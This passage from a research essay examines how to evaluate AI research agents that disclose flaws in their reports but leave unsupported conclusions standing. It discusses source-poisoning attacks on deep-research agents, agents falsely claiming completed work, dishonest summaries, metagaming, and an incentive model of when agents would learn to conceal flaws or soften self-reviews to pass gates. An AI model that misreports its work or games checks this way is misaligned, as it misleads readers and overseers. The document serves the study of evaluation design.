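The model rejected 85% of its own wrong answers, compared with 56% for the reviewer from another model family. But in 24 of the 59 cases where it rejected its own answer, it then returned the same answer. In those cases, as in the load-forecasting report, the model criticised its work but left it unchanged, even though this workflow, unlike that one, asked for a revision.

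Ignoring the criticism often turned out well. The model rejected 18 of its correct answers but kept 15 of them anyway, and it changed the other three to wrong ones. Tanveer calculates that if it had acted on every false rejection, it would have had fewer correct answers than with no review. This supports Agolli's warning about making an agent act on all its self-criticism, although the danger depends on how often the criticism is wrong.

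The reviewer from another model family did no damage, and its gain of 12 correct answers over no review is statistically significant, though its advantage over self-review is not. The study used only one model to solve the problems, and their numerical answers are much easier to check than the conclusion of a report.

For a research report, the reviewer also needs to see how the agent did the work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an audit by Luo and colleagues of AI-written research with hidden methodological failures. Audits based on the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate, barely better than guessing on a balanced set of cases, but accuracy rose to 81.5% when the audits included files from the research process. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a related weakness in automated reviewers. Their reviews and scores barely differed between changes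 that damaged a paper's soundness and superficial edits.

An agent that can run experiments can fix many flaws if the reviewer's comments are good. The agent in Vats and colleagues' study resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines and unsupported claims, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. The average score from an independent AI reviewer rose from 5.50 to 6.15, counting each paper's best version. Five rounds of revision took about nine hours and cost about $65 per paper.

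This approach might have repaired the load-forecasting study, because a missing or broken baseline is a problem of execution. But Vats and colleagues told the agent to keep each paper's central contribution. The agent had to record a criticism as unresolved if answering it would require changing that contribution. A system with this rule can't withdraw a claim when it fails to repair the evidence for it.

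### Rewriting the report

A reviewer can also change the text directly. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) seeded the sources available to research agents with credible-looking documents that supported a false conclusion. Another agent running on the same model then searched for evidence and corrected each finished report claim by claim.

Without a defence, between 60% and 76% of the reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. After another agent rewrote the reports, 20% to 58% did. Telling the original agent to verify its sources instead reduced the share to between 37% and 57%. Using both defences worked best for two of the models, but 62% of Intern-S1-Pro's reports adopted the false conclusion, more than with either defence alone. The rewriting agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first agent, so it could also find and accept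 the misleading documents.

The adoption rate measures only what happened to the false conclusion. A rewriter that also weakened many true claims would score just as well, so these results don't show how often true claims were weakened. The method would need access to the agent's trace to catch a flaw in the agent's experiment, since no web search would reveal that a network had failed to train.

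Checking individual claims can find problems that checking numbers can't. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a claim auditor that examined a paper written by an earlier version of the same system. The auditor flagged several sentences that presented a hypothesis as a finding, an error that can occur even when every number in the sentence is right.

Revising a long report can also damage the parts that were sound. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, gave five research systems feedback on their own reports and asked for a new version. The systems made more than 90% of the requested changes. But when the feedback concerned content, an average of 31% of the points the earlier report had covered became less complete or disappeared, and 21% did even when the feedback concerned only formatting.

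Chen and colleagues also tried simply asking the systems to reflect on the report and revise it. Coverage improved in only one of the five systems. Another, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, removed every citation from 68% of its revised reports. A request to reconsider can therefore make a report harder to check without improving its conclusions.

Later rounds of revision can undo earlier corrections. When Sonar received new feedback each round, it satisfied 90% of the requests after the first revision, but its fourth version satisfied only 66% of all the requests made up to that point. An agent could narrow its conclusion in one draft and broaden it again while fixing something else.

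A separate editing agent reduced the damage. For content feedback, it cut the share of points lost from about 30% to 11% for OpenAI's system and from 26% to 10% for the open system DR Tulu. But in both cases, citations in the revised reports supported the claims less often than before. Giving several criticisms at once also did less damage than giving one. These measurements cover only coverage and citations, so they don't show how often a revision turns an unwarranted conclusion into a warranted one.

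### Blocking delivery until the problem is fixed

All of these remedies let the agent deliver the report even if it ignores the criticism. A gate is a check that the report must pass before delivery. In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system of gates for brain-imaging studies. A language model first writes a plan that specifies the claim, the data, the analysis and the standard of success. Software then locks the plan, runs the analysis and determines whether the agent may report the claim.

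The software applies up to five tests. It checks whether the result is still significant after correcting for every comparison the agent tried, whether the analysis accounts for differences between scanners and sites, and whether the sample is large enough. It also checks whether most reasonable alternative analyses agree and whether the effect appears in a second dataset.

Wei and colleagues tried the system on 150 deliberately flawed claims. The strictest standard, which requires all five tests, accepted none of them, and the looser standards accepted at most 3%. Four other methods, including AI judges and a simple significance test, accepted 23% to 38%. These methods were especially bad at spotting flawed claims from studies in which patients and healthy volunteers came mostly from different scanning sites. The AI judges accepted most of these claims even though they had been shown how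 strongly site and group were linked.

This comparison favours the gates because Wei and colleagues built the flawed claims to break the rules the gates enforce. A harder test used 19 real claims that the scientific literature does not support. Two of them (11%) passed the strictest standard.

The gates also held back many claims that the literature supports. The strictest standard withheld about 30 of 51 such claims (59%). But 87% of the withheld claims failed to replicate in the second dataset, and only about four replicated. Some of the claims that failed to replicate may still be true, but withholding them was reasonable under the grader's test because the available data did not support reporting them as confirmed.

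The gates can lead to repairs as well as withdrawals. In one case, the software withheld a claim that the fluid-filled spaces in the brain are larger in older healthy people. The scans had been processed with different versions of the image-processing program, and the version was associated with age. The model then proposed three new analyses. The software rejected one because it restricted the sample in a way the rules did not allow. The other two adjusted for the program version and passed every test. They also held up on data that Wei and colleagues had set aside, while the original claim did not.

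Most withheld claims were not rescued this way. When GPT-5.5 received the reasons for 215 failures and had three rounds to revise, it found a passing analysis for only 11% of them. Only 17% of the revised analyses tested on the reserved data succeeded, though that was about twice the rate for the two other kinds of feedback tested.

An agent that keeps trying after a gate rejects its conclusion will eventually pass a test by luck, and could replace one unsupported conclusion with another. CONFIRM makes the significance test stricter with every new hypothesis. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes back to searching for ideas when an experiment finds no effect. The system therefore needs similar protection, and it uses software to check for multiple comparisons.

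A gate can also make an agent narrow its claim. *ResearchLoop* (2026) applied its own gate to the claim that the system reduces unsupported claims. The gate blocked the claim in early versions, when there was no controlled test. After a controlled test, it allowed the claim only for the kind of automated audit tested.

A gate checks a report only against the conditions someone chose. The gate in *MIRA* (2026) sends drafts back with repair instructions until they have the right length, working links and other observable features. It then locks the approved text, which prevents later edits from undoing a correction. The system's designers acknowledge that a report can meet all these conditions and still be wrong.

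For the load-forecasting study, a useful rule would forbid the abstract from comparing a method with any baseline whose R² is below a set minimum. Software could read the R² from the trace, and if it was too low, the agent would have to retrain the network or remove the comparison. But someone would need to know in advance that R² matters and what minimum is reasonable.

A more general rule could block any report if the agent states in its own review that the main finding is unsupported. This rule would have stopped the load-forecasting report even if no one had thought of R². But an agent that knew the rule could get its report through by writing a milder review. Rocchia's model wrote that nothing was open in about 70% of the logs with missing data, even though it had nothing to gain.

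## How honesty evaluations should score disclosure without correction

If an agent loses points whenever it criticises its own work, training may teach it to stop, but if it loses none, it has little reason to correct its conclusions. Evaluators therefore have to decide how to score an agent that admits a flaw but leaves it in place. Existing tests would score such an admission very differently from one another.

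### What existing tests would make of the load-forecasting report

*The MASK Benchmark* tests whether models say what they believe. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, grade answers with ten LLM judges, one of which has a rubric for honesty. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose that developers test for dishonest claims the way they test for software bugs. *Into the Unknown* checks the integrity of papers that agents wrote on open scientific problems, and only 21 of 135 passed.

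Nobody has run the load-forecasting report through these tests, but their published rules suggest what would happen.

| Test | What the judge compares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | The model's statement and its belief | Not a lie |
| Sprejer and colleagues, honesty rubric | The answer and a standard of candour | 3 or more out of 4 |
| Sprejer and colleagues, logical-consistency rubric | Parts of the answer with each other | 0.9 or less out of 4 |
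| Xiao and colleagues | The final explicit claim and the model's judgement | No honesty bug |
| *Into the Unknown*, integrity check | The paper, its code and logs, and rules for the task | Fail if the rules cover weak baselines |

MASK gives a model a reason to lie, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement, and also asks it about the same fact three times without pressure. The model has lied if its neutral answers are consistent and its statement conflicts with them. If the load-forecasting agent were asked neutrally whether a simple model can beat a deep network at this task, it would probably reply that its experiment didn't settle the question. MASK would then have no belief to compare with the abstract. The benchmark also deliberately leaves out deception by omission. It would catch a different offence, in which an agent knew its network had failed but wrote that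 the network had trained well.

A model can also score well on MASK by not committing to an answer. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and evasive answers don't count as lies. In the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in only 26.6% of cases, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46%.

Sprejer and colleagues' honesty rubric gives its top mark to answers that volunteer their limitations, and a separate judge assesses factual accuracy. The load-forecasting agent stated its worst flaw plainly, so it should score well. A strict judge could object that the abstract is overconfident, but the rubric doesn't specify how close a caveat must be to the claim it qualifies. The logical-consistency rubric caps the score at 0.9 for any direct contradiction, and a report that leads with a finding it later calls uninterpretable comes close to contradicting itself directly.

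The overall grade therefore depends on how much weight each judge's score gets. When Sprejer and colleagues trained a model to predict simulated readers' preferences from the ten scores, logical consistency was among the most influential scores and honesty among the least. The simulated readers were language models playing characters such as a professor or a chief executive, so the result is weak evidence of what people want. The judges saw only the question and the answer, so they couldn't have checked whether a network had trained.

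Xiao and colleagues define an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's judgement when it makes the claim, in a setting that requires faithful reporting. They exclude implied claims, omissions and differences in confidence. The load-forecasting abstract only implies that simple models can win, so it contains no bug. Even an explicit version might not count as a bug, because the definition uses the model's final claim after any retraction, and the review at the end of the file could count as a retraction. This is a sensible way to define a lie, but it means an abstract that many people will read alone can pass because of a retraction on the last page.

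*Into the Unknown* comes closer to testing whether a conclusion is warranted. For each of 15 problems, a scientist proposed a follow-up to their own paper and helped write the conditions it had to meet. A paper that fails any item fails the integrity check. Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed completed work. Only 21 had misleading comparisons or conclusions. The load-forecasting report would probably avoid the three common failures, since its numbers came from its own runs and it described the network it had trained.

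Whether disclosure is enough would depend on the task's rules. In a task about choosing where to take measurements, agents may rebuild part of the supplied software if they disclose and justify it. But a task on colour vision requires agents to compare their explanation with the best-performing of several rivals, and its integrity rubric rejects weakened controls. A network that didn't train is a weakened control, so under a rule like this the paper would fail even though the agent admitted the problem.

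*Into the Unknown* also scores integrity separately from whether the research met the scientist's standard. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers but met the standard on none. Separate scores help when an agent honestly reports a disappointing result. In one run, GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that its method had missed a target for data efficiency and had done worse than the baseline on three further materials, then wrote its paper around those results. The researchers criticise it for giving up too soon. But a paper that concludes "our method missed the target" can be well supported, and an evaluator shouldn't confuse it with one that claims success and discloses the failure later.

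### Honesty scores in system cards

Developers report their own honesty tests in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 95.4% for honesty on MASK, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 4a*, from the same summary, gives it 10 out of 10 for honesty in agentic coding when it had a system prompt. Researchers can also raise MASK scores directly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) increased Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activations. None of these figures shows how often a model leaves an unsupported conclusion standing.

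A test of how agents summarise their own work is more relevant. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post about a later Anthropic card, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Yet *Into the Unknown* reports that all 15 of Fable 5's papers failed the integrity check, and 9 contained false claims of completed work.

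Both results may be right. Fable 5 typically spent about seven hours on a paper, which had to pass every item in the rubric, so it had many more chances to fail than in a short summary. A low rate of dishonesty on coding summaries is therefore weak evidence that a model's research reports can be trusted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

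### How much credit should an admission get?

The argument for full credit is that the load-forecasting agent hid nothing. Anyone who read the whole file could discount the result, and an agent punished for admitting weaknesses might stop admitting them. If a report can state a conclusion and its weaknesses and leave experts to judge, the agent has done its job. But if an admission earns as much credit as a correction, the agent has no reason to do the extra work of correcting its conclusion.

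At the other extreme, Fei and colleagues told their judge to give no credit for disclosure without correction, a rule that suits people who read only the abstract. The danger is that an agent that says nothing about a flaw then scores at least as well as one that discloses it, and better whenever the judge misses the flaw.

Partial credit is a compromise between these positions. Another option is to score separately whether the agent disclosed the flaw and whether its conclusion was warranted.

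A simple model shows when each approach would teach concealment. Suppose an agent has found a flaw that undercuts its conclusion. It can correct the conclusion for a score of c, but correcting costs it k in effort and lost prestige. It can disclose the flaw and keep the conclusion for a score of d. Or it can conceal the flaw, which earns u if the judge misses it and a penalty of p if the judge catches it. The chance of being caught is q. Correcting should pay best and concealing worst, so d has to satisfy:

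(1 − q)u − qp < d < c − k

To illustrate with invented numbers, let u = p = 1, q = 0.4, c = 0.8 and k = 0.3. Concealing is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and correcting is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the credit for disclosure alone should be between 0.2 and 0.5.

The next table shows which option scores highest under each of three scoring rules when only the chance of being caught varies. Where correcting scores highest, the table also shows the best option for an agent that can't correct, perhaps because it doesn't know how or has run out of time.

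| Chance of catching concealment | No credit (d = 0) | Partial credit (d = 0.35) | Full credit (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Conceal | Conceal | Disclose |
| 40% | Correct, or else conceal | Correct, or else disclose | Disclose |
| 60% | Correct, or else disclose | Correct, or else disclose | Disclose |

The fear that penalties teach concealment is therefore justified when judges catch few concealed flaws, but much less so when they catch most of them. With these numbers, no value of d works if the chance of being caught is 25% or less, because concealing a flaw then scores at least as well on average as correcting it. Any credit large enough to make disclosure score better than concealment would also make it score better than correction. The evaluator's best option is then to give disclosure full credit, because an unsupported conclusion is better with an admission than without one.

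It's hard to say what q is in practice, but *Beyond fabrication* offers a clue for one kind of flaw. Human annotators found 47 numbers in agents' papers that were real values taken from the wrong experiment, measure or run. An LLM given the same evidence as the annotators accepted 19 of them, so it caught about 60%. But nothing suggests that the agents had tried to hide these mistakes, and an agent that learned to conceal flaws might be caught less often.

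An evaluator can make up for poor detection with a heavier penalty. If q is only 0.2, tripling the penalty brings the value of concealment back down to 0.2, so scores between 0.2 and 0.5 for disclosure without correction work again. But a heavier penalty also makes false accusations more harmful. If the judge wrongly accuses 5% of the agents that disclose or correct a flaw, and each gets the penalty instead of its score, only scores between 0.37 and 0.48 work. If it wrongly accuses 10%, no score works.

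It may be easier to raise the reward for correcting. The load-forecasting agent could have withdrawn its comparison by rewriting a sentence or two. It would mainly have lost an impressive result, and the evaluator decides how much that loss matters. A grader that gives a good score to "our network did not train, so we draw no comparison" gives agents a reason to withdraw unsupported claims without threatening a penalty.

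The penalty also shouldn't depend on whether the agent knew about the flaw. Suppose an agent that never checks its work gets zero, instead of the penalty of 1, when the judge finds a flaw. Its expected score on flawed work is then 0.6, more than the 0.5 it would get for finding and correcting the flaw, so training would favour agents that don't check.

AI models can be aware of such incentives. OpenAI's card has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. The mathematical model above assumes that an agent weighs its options, but training can also produce habits that the agent didn't choose. The inequality is best used to check whether a scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour, not to set a precise value for d.

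### Keeping the scores separate

Partial credit is hard to set because tasks differ in how easily a flaw can be hidden and how much work it takes to correct. A value of 0.35 would be too low for flaws that are easy to hide and too high where the correction takes days. Scoring the disclosure and the conclusion separately avoids most of this problem, provided that the judge who decides whether the conclusion is warranted never sees the agent's admission.

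Suppose this judge works only from the trace and the conclusion, and catches the flaw 40% of the time. A second judge gives a bonus, h, to every report with no undisclosed serious flaw, including reports that were sound from the start. With the same numbers as before, concealing is worth 0.2, disclosing 0.2 + h and correcting 0.5 + h. Any positive bonus therefore ranks the options correctly, with correcting first and concealing last. If the first judge caught only 20% of flaws, the agent would do best to disclose without correcting, but it would still gain nothing by concealing.

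OpenAI's confession training keeps its rewards separate for the same reason. If the judge that scores whether a conclusion is warranted could read the admission, disclosing would guarantee the penalty of 1, and the bonus would have to exceed 1.2 for disclosure to score higher than concealment.

The drawback is that the judge has to ignore useful evidence. Without the agent's review, a judge might miss the broken network and mark the conclusion as warranted. That may be acceptable in training, where the aim is to shape behaviour over many reports. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular report should use everything in it, including the agent's own criticism. Evaluators could therefore record two verdicts on whether the conclusion is warranted, one without the admission for training and one with it for readers.

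Tool calls and result files are a safer basis than a model's private reasoning for judging whether its claims are supported. Xiao and colleagues want to compare a model's claims with its private reasoning, but they warn that training against that reasoning could lead models to obscure it. An agent could leave its doubts out of its reasoning, but it would have to delete or falsify logs to hide a failed training run recorded in them.

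### Rules for advertisers and accountants

Regulators have long dealt with people who make a misleading statement and disclose the truth elsewhere. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2013 guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures*, allows a disclosure to qualify or limit a claim but not to make up for a false one. If the disclosure contradicts the claim, the advertiser has to change the claim.

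For example, a shop can advertise "free delivery" with "on orders over $50" beside it, because the condition only narrows the offer. A shop that charges everyone for delivery can't advertise "free delivery" and list the charge in a footnote. The rule thus allows limitations that bound a claim but not ones that undercut it. Under the guidance, advertisers should also put a disclosure as close as possible to the claim it qualifies, so even an acceptable limitation can be in the wrong place.

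International accounting standards have a similar rule. Under IAS 1, which covers the presentation of financial statements, a company can't correct an inappropriate accounting policy by disclosing it or explaining it in the notes. (The rule moves to IAS 8 in January 2027.) A company that records a $5 million loan as revenue has to correct the revenue figure, even if a note clearly describes the loan.

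IAS 1 allows for cases where correction is impossible. In the very rare case where following a standard would make the accounts misleading but the law forbids the company to depart from it, the company must disclose the adjustments that would have made the accounts fair. An agent could do the same if it has to fill in a fixed field, such as "Which model is better?", that has no "unknown" option. It should state next to the answer that the experiment supports neither model.

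These rules concern people with something to sell or investors to satisfy, whose motives may differ from an agent's. But the rules determine whether the claim itself is acceptable, regardless of motive, so an evaluator can reward candour separately.

### Scoring one conclusion at a time

An evaluator could apply separate scores by following the same steps for each main conclusion:

1. **Find the conclusion.** Take the claim in the abstract or final answer that a reader would act on, along with any recommendation. In the load-forecasting report, this is the 22.4% improvement and the suggestion that a simple model can beat a deep network.
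2. **Judge warrant from the trace.** Show a judge the trace and the conclusion, but none of the agent's caveats. With an R² of 0.076 for the network, the conclusion is unwarranted.
3. **Classify the limitations.** Have another judge, who hasn't seen that verdict, label each limitation as undercutting, bounding or general. The broken baseline is undercutting.
4. **Check whether the claim changed.** Compare the conclusion with the limitations and with any earlier drafts in the trace, to see whether the agent made a correction. The load-forecasting agent didn't.
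5. **Read the abstract alone.** Ask someone who has seen nothing else what they now believe and what they would do. If they would switch to the simple model because of the comparison, the abstract has misled them.
6. **Repeat the task with sound work.** Compare the agent's caveats when the experiment is flawed with its caveats when the experiment is sound.

In the second step, software can help check where numbers came from. *Beyond fabrication* describes a program that looks for each reported number in the agent's result files and checks whether the label there matches the sentence in the paper. It also tries slightly altered numbers to check that the match isn't a coincidence. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But a traceable number can still fail to support the conclusion, as the 22.4% did because the experiment it came from was broken.

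The fourth step is the hardest to automate. Rocchia's LLM judge couldn't reliably tell caveats from refusals, so people should check a sample of these verdicts. *The MASK Benchmark* found that asking an LLM directly whether two statements agreed was unreliable, so it used an LLM to extract the position taken in each statement and software to compare the positions. An evaluator could similarly have one judge write down what the abstract claims and another write down what the evidence supports, then compare the two.

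Four versions of the load-forecasting report would produce these results:

| Version | Conclusion warranted | Serious flaw disclosed | Groundless caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads with 22.4% and admits that the network is broken | No | Yes | No |
| Leads with 22.4% and has no review | No | No | No |
| States that the network did not train and draws no comparison | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a working network and a fair comparison, but calls the baseline "probably broken" | Yes | No flaw to disclose | Yes |

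The last version shows that the evaluator needs sound cases, because an agent could otherwise earn the disclosure bonus by calling every baseline broken. An evaluator could create a matched pair by giving the agent the same project twice, once with working code for the network and once with a training setting that stops the network from learning. If the agent notices and fixes the bad setting, that counts as a correction.

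Suppose an agent calls the baseline broken in 80% of flawed projects and 70% of sound ones. Its apparent candour is mostly habit, and only the 10-percentage-point difference could reflect the state of the work. With 50 projects of each kind, chance could easily produce a difference that large.

The main figure in an evaluation should be the share of all flawed conclusions that the agent corrected, with the share it disclosed reported alongside. Suppose two agents each start with 100 flawed conclusions. Agent A discloses the flaw in 60 and corrects 30 of those, while Agent B discloses 10 and corrects 8. If evaluators counted only disclosed flaws, Agent B would score 80% and Agent A 50%, even though Agent B found or admitted fewer flaws and left 92 unsupported conclusions standing, compared with Agent A's 70.

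### How far judges can be trusted

Verdicts on integrity can depend on the judge. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers from *Into the Unknown* using the official rubric and instructions. The original judge, GPT-6-Astra, had passed 6 of them. Claude passed 12, including 7 that GPT-6-Astra had failed, and failed 1 that GPT-6-Astra had passed. The sample deliberately included several passing papers, so these counts don't estimate pass rates for the whole benchmark. But the judges disagreed on 8 of the 30 papers, so one of them must be wrong about each, though the comparison doesn't show which one.

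The strict passing rule makes such disagreements more likely. The original judge assessed about 18 integrity items per paper, and one failed item fails the whole paper. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of items at random, a flawless paper would have about a 70% chance of passing. At 5%, its chance would drop to about 40%.

This also helps explain an odd result in *Into the Unknown*. When each judge graded 52 papers four times, Claude gave individual integrity items the same rating in all four runs 93% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-6-Astra. But Claude's pass/fail verdict was the same in all four runs for only 69% of papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6-Astra. A judge can rate most items consistently and still be inconsistent on the one that decides the verdict. Scoring each conclusion separately limits the effect of such a mistake.

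Scientists read papers by three agents and listed the papers' faults. Where the rubrics covered a major weakness that a scientist had raised, the automated judge agreed with the scientist 83% of the time. This is encouraging, but the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so it can't measure how often the judge fails sound work. Those false accusations narrow the range of safe scores in the incentive model.

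A judge may also favour models from its own developer. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6-Astra with every developer's agents, but most of all with Anthropic's, whose items it failed 8.6 percentage points less often. The difference was 2.2 points for OpenAI's agents. These gaps could be due to chance or to the different software the judges ran in, but using judges from more than one developer would still be an easy precaution.

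Cautious wording is another source of bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports the effect of adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to short answers without changing their content. A small judge model, Llama-3-8B, accepted 95% of one set of correct answers in their original form but only 48% when they expressed doubt. The larger Llama-3-70B dropped only from 95% to 92%, and the wording didn't sway human judges. When judge models chose between two answers, adding doubt to the stronger model's answer switched their preference to the weaker model's in more than 30% of cases.

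These judges are now old, and newer ones can favour caution, as the AI reviewers did in Liao and colleagues' study of scientific paragraphs. The direction of the bias may depend on the judge or the kind of text, since doubt looks like weakness in a quiz answer and like rigour in a paper. In a disclosure score, a bias against doubt would penalise agents for admitting flaws, while a bias towards it would reward needless caveats.

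Before using a judge, evaluators can test whether caveats elsewhere in a report affect the judge's verdict on the conclusion. They could take reports with known verdicts, add or remove routine caveats in the limitations section, and count how often the verdict changes. They should keep the conclusion's wording the same, because "may reduce errors" is a weaker claim than "reduces errors" and can deserve a different verdict.

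Judges should also be able to answer that they can't tell. In a held-out test sample, the number-checking program in *Beyond fabrication* left 31 numbers uncertified, and human annotators could find the right source for 19 of them. An evaluator that treated every uncertified number as false would have been wrong about most of them. If a judge can neither confirm nor fault a conclusion, a person should look at the trace before the agent is penalized.
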